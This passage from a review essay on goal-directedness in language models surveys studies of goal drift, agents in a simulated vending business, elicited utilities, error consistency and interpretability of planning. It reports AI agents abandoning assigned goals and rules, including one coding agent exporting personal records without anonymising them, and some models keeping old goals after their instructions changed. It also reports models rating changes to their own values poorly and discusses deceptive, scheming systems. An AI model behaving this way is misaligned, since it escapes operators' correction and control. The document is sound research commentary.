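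In the second task, the model has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it also has to build them, while one action in five goes wrong at random and Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt the work. The fourth adds unknown heights, so the model has to measure, plan and build. Everitt and colleagues gave these tasks to eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

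Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. They seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks themselves, but the shortfall was too small to be certain. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to a given design, but they scored lower because they did no better than the others when building was part of a larger task. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

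Longer text doesn't fully explain this, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation than when they had to organise the steps themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed. In a separate test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Outside the Gemini family, models with higher scores on the main tasks were also more inclined to rebuild.

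The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model, not just the task. But a low score may not mean a weak goal. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be putting that aim ahead of building the tower. The tasks are also small, so they show how fully a model pursues a goal but little about how long it can keep one.

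### A fund manager under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested whether a model keeps an assigned goal through a long task. They put a model in charge of investments at a fictional firm, Apex Capital, and told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Stocks that suited one goal worked against the other. In each simulated quarter, the model received new prices and could buy and sell.

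For 30 quarters, the text the model received also pushed it towards the other goal. News articles praised competitors who followed a different strategy, stakeholders sent worried emails, and colleagues asked distracting technical questions. If the model started to buy the wrong stocks, it read articles approving of the change. Nobody directly told it to change its goal. The drift score compares its purchases under pressure with those it made without pressure. If it normally put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal but only 60% under pressure, the score was 0.2.

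When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9 by the end, meaning they had switched almost completely to the other goal. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. All four drifted less when the assigned goal was to cut emissions, scoring between 0.25 and 0.37. Prompting them to treat the assigned goal as their "one and only goal" and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

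Under the simple prompt, the models may have reconsidered what the firm wanted rather than lost their goal, as a human fund manager might if pension-fund clients wrote to complain about pollution. On Bratman's account of plans, an agent should reconsider when the right kind of thing happens, and the simple prompt left unclear whether the clients' opinions counted. The stronger prompt made that clear, so results under it are better evidence about persistence.

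The harder test used the stronger prompt. The model had to pursue profit temporarily, as a means of reducing emissions later, and switch back once the fund had grown to a certain size. It had to detect that point without being told. The temporary phase lasted 2 to 64 quarters, and the longest came to about 90,000 tokens.

In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch. Its one serious lapse was a failure to sell many of the stocks it already had, which happened after the longest phase, with the emails and articles also pushing it towards profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without that pressure. When the researchers asked the models at the end what goal they were following, the answers generally matched their behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always stated the assigned goal, while GPT-4o mini usually stated something else under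 pressure.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction was not the main problem. When they instead kept the fund's holdings but erased the record of how the model had acquired them, drift no longer grew with the length of the phase. The record of the model's earlier actions therefore seems to cause the drift, because a text containing dozens of purchases for profit makes another one more likely. Replacing the model's earlier messages with gibberish also increased drift, which supports this explanation, though most of the correlations in that test were not statistically significant.

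This complicates the calculation about returning, which gives the agent the same chance of recovery at every step off course. If every wrong purchase adds to the pattern that the model continues, it becomes less likely to return the longer it stays off course. Correcting it early would then help much more than correcting it late.

### Drift taken over from another model

Newer models resist the original pressures much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the 30-quarter test with a strengthened version of the explicit prompt on GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, drifted beyond minor fluctuations.

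The researchers then had the newer models continue a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. The instruction at the top was still to maximise profits. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then they rewrote its instruction to make cutting emissions the goal, without sending any message about the change.

| Model | After taking over the drifting transcript | After the researchers rewrote its own instruction |
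|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning | Tended to take over some of the drift | Continued with the old goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Adopted the new goal |
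| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | Took over the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Took over the drift | Continued with the old goal |

The last column bears on Christiano's point that whoever writes the prompt controls what such a system wants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing a goal that no longer appeared in their instructions. The record of their purchases still reflected the old goal, so an operator who rewrites an agent's instructions halfway through a task can't assume that the agent will follow the new ones. The system as a whole kept the goal because of this stored text, and nothing suggests that the same network would favour profit in a fresh conversation.

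In the most demanding version, the models took over from GPT-4o mini, which had followed a temporary goal of cutting emissions for 32 quarters and then drifted when it should have returned to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others identified profit as the current goal and directed new spending towards it, but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited. An agent can evidently identify its goal and still fail to act on part of it, even when the instruction is in its context.

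Models that obeyed their system prompt more strictly did not always drift less. Menon and colleagues tested obedience by having the user's message contradict the system prompt. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B was the next most obedient, but it drifted badly in other tests. Results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, which required little more than sorting a list, and most recovered well after taking over a transcript that had already drifted.

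*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents would keep to a standing rule over 12 consecutive requests, despite comments in the code that favoured breaking it. One rule told the agent to save time by reusing a stored login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it showed little drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 also kept to rules that favoured privacy or security better than to some of the opposite rules. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, since comments in the code could lead it to export personal records without anonymising them.

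If drift were only forgetting, it should be about equally common in both directions. The asymmetry suggests that the assigned rule was competing with tendencies from training, and that drift is sometimes a move towards those tendencies. However, some of the comments were close to instructions. The most severe in the privacy experiment was a "mandatory" compliance notice, which cited a legal department warning about fines and prohibited what the rule required, with immediate effect. A careful programmer who found it would probably stop following the rule too, or at least ask someone. Saebo and colleagues also tested only three pairs of values, all related to safety, in small codebases.

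These studies suggest that by late 2025 the better models could hold a clearly stated goal for dozens of steps despite persistent argument. They were much less reliable when the text already contained a long record of someone pursuing a different goal. Developers have released stronger models since then. All these experiments also used choices between two opposed options with a clear right answer, which are simpler than most real work.

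### A simulated vending business

Running a business gives an agent more ways to lose track of its goal. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine with $500 in cash and a $2 daily fee. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices, fill the machine and collect the money. Each task was simple, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used around 25 million tokens. The model could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so the scaffold also gave it places to keep notes.

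| Operator | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on average than the person, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Its shortest run ended after about 18 simulated days. In that run, it treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, so its attempts to fill the machine failed. It also wrongly treated ten days without sales as the end of the business. It wrote urgent emails to executives, announced that the business was closing, and then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

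This agent stopped selling drinks and reported a crime, but a person who sincerely believed that the business had failed, and that someone was still taking money from it, might do the same. The agent had formed false beliefs and couldn't correct them. That is evidence that it was unreliable, but poor evidence that it no longer cared about profit. Other runs fit a loss of purpose better. For long periods, o3-mini did little except wait for the next day while its stock ran out.

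Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these breakdowns and the point at which the model's visible history filled up. Notes didn't reliably help either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary at the end of each day but never looked anything up in these summaries. Notes can bring an agent back to its goal only if the agent reads them, so having a memory tool is weak evidence that a system will persist in its goal.

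Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made it harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version that runs for a full simulated year, adds suppliers who work against the agent, and averages each model's score over five runs. When Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn $206 a day for 302 days, or more than $60,000. It thought models were getting better at staying coherent and attributed the remaining gap to missing analytical skills.

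The latest results come from a competitive version, in which several agents each run a machine and can email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This figure can't be compared with scores from the solo version, because rivals affect what each machine can earn. But Opus 5 and its rivals ran their businesses for a simulated year, whereas in the first study every model's average run stopped selling within about 100 days.

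GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. It might have forgotten the agreement, which would be a failure to persist, or it might have proposed the minimum so that it could undercut the others, which would be a determined pursuit of profit. The final balance would not show which explanation was right. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, makes the general point that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

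### Longer tasks and the claim about wanting

Soares predicted that wanting, in his behavioural sense, would grow as AI systems became able to complete longer tasks. The research organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its figures for recent models downwards by up to 20%. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from May 2026, gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

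Suppose that a fatal failure is equally likely in every minute of human working time. A model that completes half of all 3.5-minute tasks then has an 18% chance of failing in each minute, while one that completes half of all 16-hour tasks has a chance of about 0.07%. The second model may make mistakes very rarely, or it may make ten times as many and repair nine out of ten. Either way, it stays on task far longer than models did in 2023, which is an increase in wanting on Soares's definition.

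One of Soares's critics answered him in 2023 by predicting that AI systems would manage long tasks without any general goal-directedness that carried over from one situation to another. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI-written novels would do at least as well as randomly chosen bookshop novels in blind comparisons, and thought it very likely that a mere tool could write them. Another participant pointed out that the critic had explained how to judge the novels but not how to judge whether the system that wrote them was still a tool, which was the point in dispute.

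The drift experiments partly test this. If success at long tasks required a goal that carried over between situations, the models that persist best should be the hardest to redirect. In the tests by Menon and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was the best at holding its assigned goal under pressure, but it also adopted a new goal as soon as its instructions changed. The models that kept pursuing the old goal were among those that more easily picked up another model's drift. This favours the counter-prediction, at least for goals that a prompt assigns. None of the experiments looked for unassigned goals, so they don't test Soares's further claim that training may give a model an aim of its own.

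METR's figures can't settle that question either. Each task comes with its own instruction, so a model could succeed at all of them by doing whatever it was told and then stopping. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) criticise such benchmarks, including METR's and Vending-Bench, for mixing up ability and agency. They want separate measures of how far a system persists despite obstacles, how far it can proceed without supervision, and how consistently it keeps the same preferences across tasks. A model's time horizon could lengthen because it improved on the first two measures, or because it got better at programming, without its preferences becoming more consistent.

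Success may even become weaker evidence of a model's goals as models improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong internal objective may still look competent and helpful, because behaving well serves that objective too. Two agents that finish the same 16-hour programming task get the same score, even if only one would have stopped if its operator had cancelled the job in the tenth hour.

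## Experiments on preferences that no one assigned

The drift experiments tested only goals that came from an instruction. Christiano objects that whoever writes the prompt controls such a system's goals. This objection would be weaker if models also had preferences that nobody gave them and that stayed the same across prompts. Researchers have looked for such preferences mainly by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checking whether the choices are consistent with one another.

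### Consistent and circular choices

Suppose a model has to say which it would prefer in each pair drawn from three options: a kayak, a horse and a furnished flat in New York.

| Choice | Consistent answers | Circular answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flat or horse | Flat | Flat |
| Horse or kayak | Horse | Horse |
| Flat or kayak | Flat | Kayak |

The consistent answers fit a utility function that gives the flat 3, the horse 2 and the kayak 1, because the model always picks the outcome with the higher number. No numbers fit the circular answers, because the flat would need a higher number than the horse, the horse a higher number than the kayak, and the kayak a higher number than the flat. An agent that acted on these preferences would swap its flat for the kayak, the kayak for the horse and the horse for the flat, and could repeat this forever.

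There are eight ways to answer three two-choice questions, and two of them are circular, so a model that answered at random would give circular answers a quarter of the time.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options. Circular preferences were rarer in more capable models, and the largest models showed them in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes.

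The models didn't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))).

The function Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability, which is one half when there is no gap. If the flat has an average utility of 1 and the horse 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the flat 84% of the time. The researchers used the fitted function to predict answers they had left out of the fitting. The predictions became steadily more accurate as the models got larger.

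Larger models also valued gambles more consistently. If a model gives $100 a utility of 4 and $0 a utility of 0, it should give a coin flip between them a utility of 2, the average. The larger the model, the closer its utilities for gambles came to the averages calculated this way. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "value systems have already emerged in AIs".

Consistency alone is weak evidence for this, because a model that always picked the option that came first in the alphabet would never contradict itself. But translating the options would change the ranking such a rule produced. The researchers put the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, in different wordings and with different labels for the options. They also placed the questions inside long software logs. The resulting rankings correlated strongly with one another, so the models were responding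 to the outcomes themselves and not just to how the questions presented them.

The preferences persisted across prompts, but in all these tests the model was answering as itself. Mazeika and colleagues also had a model answer as various American politicians, using prompts that began with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden". Its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but its rankings as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13, so changing one sentence was enough to change most of the ranking. The stable preferences therefore seem to belong to the model's default character, as the role-play account would predict, rather than to the network regardless of the character it plays.

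The researchers came closest to testing whether the models act on these preferences when they asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over to another way of asking, but the models are still only saying what they would do, which falls short of wanting in Soares's sense.

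Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed. The more a reversal mattered by a model's current preferences, the lower the model tended to rate that future, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. The researchers say this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. Ward raises the opposite possibility, that a system able to reflect on its aims might decide to change them. He knew of no work that had evaluated this ability. Developers can change a model's preferences through training. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

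### When the model may decline to choose

The most widely discussed result of *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of human lives. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get these exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives in each country *X*:

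U(*N* lives in *X*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

The numbers *a* and *b* may differ between countries. But suppose for simplicity that *a* is the same for two countries and that *b* is higher by *d* in the second. The model is then indifferent between *N*₁ lives in the first country and *N*₂ in the second when

*N*₁ / *N*₂ = exp(*d* / *a*).

If *d* is 0.23 and *a* is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.3 to 1. If *d* is 0.23 but *a* is only 0.1, it is about 10 to 1. Both models have the same degree of preference between the countries, but the second model's choices depend less on how many people are in danger. A shocking exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference for one country in a model that responds weakly to numbers.

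Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing the model to choose had caused the leaning. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of the 11 countries, in both directions. When all four possible answers favoured one side or the other, GPT-4o preferred some countries to others, much as before. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. They concluded that such answers are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

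This undercuts the claim that GPT-4o has deeply ingrained biases about whose lives matter, but it doesn't remove the leaning. Developers train assistants to treat people equally, so we would expect GPT-4o to answer "No preference" whether or not it leans one way when forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright. Which result matters depends on the model's task. The forced-choice result may be irrelevant to a system that divides medicine between two hospitals, since it can split the medicine equally. But a system can't answer "No preference" when it has to send the only ambulance to one of two callers.

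Khan and colleagues retested only the comparison of lives between countries, not the 500 outcomes or the finding that larger models rarely contradict themselves. They used one model and averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. Their other experiments bear on stability more generally. They gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions from international surveys, then listed the answers in reverse order or asked for the number of an answer instead of its words. Neither change affects the meaning, yet each often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose citizens had answered the same questions (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

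They also tested preferences indirectly, by having the models judge job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated their preference between the versions. Asking for reasons first greatly changed the ratings of letters with a long-term or short-term outlook, but had almost no effect on the ratings of attitudes to hierarchy. Telling the models that they were hiring managers, job applicants or career coaches also changed some ratings. The last result is less telling, because a coach might reasonably look for different things in a letter than an employer does.

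Mazeika and colleagues found stable rankings where Khan and colleagues found unstable answers, partly because the two groups measured different things. A list that contains both a fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike has many easy comparisons, and two rankings will correlate strongly if they agree on these, even if the model's choice between the horse and the kayak keeps changing. Wide gaps between outcomes also make circular choices rare. Opinion surveys cover matters on which reasonable people differ, where a model is more likely to be close to indifferent and a change of format can alter its answer.

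The two groups also treated the order of the options differently. When the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B". Mazeika and colleagues count this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders turns it into an even split and greatly improves the fit of the utility function. That is a fair reading of what the model prefers, but if the question is asked only once, the answer will depend on the order, and so will the behaviour of a system that acts on that answer.

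The remaining disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in particular circumstances, and they don't claim that surveys of models are worthless. The evidence supports broad, fairly stable rankings in the default character, with much less stability between closely ranked options. Both groups tested models released by early 2025, and the trend towards greater consistency in larger models might have continued since.

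### Consistent errors and random ones

A preference that nobody assigned might also show up in a model's mistakes. If something in the system favoured another outcome, it should tend to go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its results scatter around their average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every mistake is the same and 1 if the mistakes show no consistent direction. For example, suppose four agents are each told on four occasions to order 20 boxes of paper.

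| Agent | Boxes ordered | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23, 23, 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 21, 25, 21, 25 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| D | 20, 20, 20, 21 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Agent A might have a standing preference for larger orders, or it might have misread the size of a box. Agent B's orders are just as far from 20 on average, but a preference for larger orders wouldn't explain them.

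Hägele and colleagues gave exam questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires to models that included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because models reason longer about hard questions, the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

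Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as consistent or became less so, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

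Claude Sonnet 4 answered one of the safety questions, about disconnection, differently in nearly every attempt. This is evidence against a settled wish to keep running, at least in that model and on that question. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives, which could make even a very capable model fail in the same way every time.

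RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. Agent D, for example, hardly ever goes wrong, yet it scores far higher for incoherence than agent C because almost all of its tiny error is random. A powerful system with the same profile could still pursue a goal very effectively. RobertM also thought the summary of the results was selective, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

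Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, apologised for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He accepted that the effect of size was complex and called the effect of task length extremely robust. He also thought that people would be much better off with a system like agent D, because if it pursued a wrong goal once, it would be unlikely to pursue the same one the next time. RobertM had complained that the paper ignored AI systems that deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want.

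That reply works only if the system misbehaves while someone is measuring it. A deceptive system that answered correctly throughout the test would add nothing to bias or variance. The exam questions also gave models little opportunity to pursue anything except the right answer, so a model could have had a strong preference about something else without revealing it.

In another reply, the researchers conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and acknowledged that they hadn't examined whether the errors within a single attempt were consistent with one another. This omission matters for stable goals because an agent could adopt a different wrong aim each time it starts and then pursue that aim for a week. Its errors across attempts would be as random as agent B's, but anyone dealing with it during that week would face a persistent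 opponent. The study therefore provides evidence about goals that last from one run to another, but little about goals that last through one task.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a hypothesis unconnected with the models could explain some of the results equally well. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies. A commenter on RobertM's post defended a looser sense of incoherence, in which the parts of a system don't work well together. By that standard, Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. A system can evidently become more powerful without coming to serve a single purpose, and lacking one doesn't necessarily make it harmless.

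### The lesson of the signing apes

Testers can also see preferences that aren't there. In the late 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee named Washoe to use 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her teachers thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she might have been signing about the water and then the bird.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares recent work on scheming by AI systems with earlier research on teaching language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could learn language. But when he analysed his recordings of every session, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, nearly all of them requests for an orange. A simpler explanation than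 language was that Nim had learned to keep signing until the food arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see similar faults in the research on scheming. Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes and often lack control conditions, which would show whether the same behaviour occurs without the supposed cause. Researchers also use words such as "scheme", which imply an intention, without saying what would count as evidence of one. The ape researchers had become attached to their animals and stood to become famous if they were right, and excitement about a startling claim can affect AI researchers too.

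The paper distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do without being told, a distinction that is especially useful for studying preferences that no one assigned. In one group of experiments, the prompt included a goal and an instruction to achieve it "at all costs". The model's behaviour may show what it can do for an assigned goal, but it is poor evidence that the model has a goal of its own. Researchers have also reported that models sometimes resist correction in tests, which raises the same question of how much the instructions caused the behaviour.

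Summerfield and colleagues think scheming is possible in principle, because training can reward the wrong thing, the training text is full of human schemes, and agents already adopt sub-goals that nobody mentioned, such as downloading a software library. They want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

Defenders of the research on scheming could reply that anecdotes are worth more here than they were in the study of apes. A single transcript is enough to show that a model can deceive a user, whereas one chance combination of signs doesn't show that a chimpanzee has language. Deception can also do harm whether or not "scheming" is the right word for it. But a company deciding whether to use an agent also needs to know how often and under what conditions the agent deceives people, and it can't learn this from a collection of the most alarming transcripts. Both sides should be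 cautious about loaded words, since saying that a model "merely predicts text" also prejudges the question.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows how controls can help. A language model had to guide an agent through a grid to a target square, and in some grids it first had to collect a key to open a door. It always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. They then gave it a choice of two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, and it collected the key 67.3% of the time. The agent reached the target in 71.4% of runs on these grids and 75.5% on identical grids without the key, a difference small enough to be chance.

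The agent's attraction to useless keys may not be a preference of its own, even though nobody told it to collect them. The prompt explained what keys and doors were for, and in stories and games a key lying in a maze is usually worth picking up, so the agent may have just continued that pattern. The researchers could test this by telling the agent that the key does nothing and seeing whether it still goes out of its way to get it.

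## Evidence from inside the network: representations of plans and goals

Researchers can record every number that an open language model computes and change those numbers while the model runs, so they can look directly for a goal inside it. Many experiments find an internal state that represents an outcome, but fewer show that the model uses that state to choose what it does.

### Reading a state and changing it

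A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. Suppose they want to know whether a network registers that a character in a story is hungry. They run the network on a thousand labelled stories and record its activity at some layer as a list of numbers *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *k*

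and answers "hungry" if the total is above zero. Training sets the numbers *w* and *k*, and the researchers then try the probe on new stories.

If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, a tiny network's activity might consist of two numbers, *u* and *v*, where *v* records whether the text is in capital letters. If the network's output is 3*u*, a probe can read *v* perfectly even though *v* has no effect on the output.

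A probe can also compute the answer itself. If a network's activity merely contains a copy of a maze, a large enough probe could learn to solve mazes, and its success wouldn't show that the network had solved the maze. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) warn in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that probes can overestimate what a network represents for this reason.

Researchers test whether a network uses an internal state by changing that state and seeing what happens to the output. In activation patching, they overwrite some of the network's activations with those from a run on a different text. In steering, they add a vector that pushes the activations towards some content.

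In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they replaced activity that represented Texas with activity that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento". The representation of Texas therefore helped produce the original answer.

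Interventions can mislead too, because they may put a network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Researchers therefore check that an unrelated change of similar size doesn't have the same effect.

### Preparing for later words

Pretraining can reward a network for preparing for later text, and Wu and colleagues asked in 2024 how much preparation this produces. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position *j*, and ∇ᵢℓⱼ is the part of the training signal that comes from the effect of position *i* on that loss, then ordinary training adjusts the weights by the sum

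Σ ∇ᵢℓⱼ, over every pair with *i* ≤ *j*.

They compared this with "myopic" training, which keeps only the terms where *i* = *j*, so that training never rewards a calculation for being useful later. If ordinary training does better, the difference measures how much the network gains by preparing for later tokens.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which it helps to prepare. At each position the network receives a random number *x* and a switch that is on with probability *p*. If the switch is off, the right answer is *x* itself. If it is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. A small network can't easily calculate ten sines at once, so it does best to calculate each sine when its number arrives and store the result.

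| Probability that the switch is on | Loss after ordinary training | Loss after myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A network that always output zero would have a loss of 1.26. In the first row, the chance that a given sine is not used at any later position is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, but the network still learned to compute it in advance under ordinary training.

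On real text, by contrast, Wu and colleagues found little preparation of this kind in small models such as GPT-2. They favoured what they call the breadcrumbs explanation, in which whatever helps with the present word also happens to help with later ones. Preparation mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible in one with 2.8 billion weights.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. The study used probes trained to read words up to five tokens ahead. The probes relied less on features that serve later positions than on features that serve the current one, the opposite of what we would expect if deliberate preparation made those words readable. Being able to read a coming word from a network's activity is thus weak evidence of a plan, since the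 present text alone may make that word likely.

How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while those trained to find paths carried much more information about later steps. One would expect training to produce this difference, because an early turn in a maze can make the exit unreachable, while an early word in a simple grammar seldom constrains how the sentence ends.

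### The end of a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning because the rhyme constrains a word well before the writer reaches it. A model could improvise the second line of a couplet and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model improvised the couplet about the rabbit. They broke the model's activity down into 30 million features, each active on a limited range of text, and traced which features affected which. Features for the sound of "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the features for those two words and added one for "green", the likely last word of the second line changed. The same intervention had no effect at any other position. Lindsey and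 colleagues conclude that the model also uses the planned word to decide how to compose the rest of the line.

A planned word in a poem is an inner goal in a modest sense, because a state inside the model represented an outcome, the model used that state to reach the outcome, and a different state led to a different result. But "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports planned words in only about half of the poems examined. It is unclear whether the model improvised the others or the researchers' features missed the plan. The paper also reports that its method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

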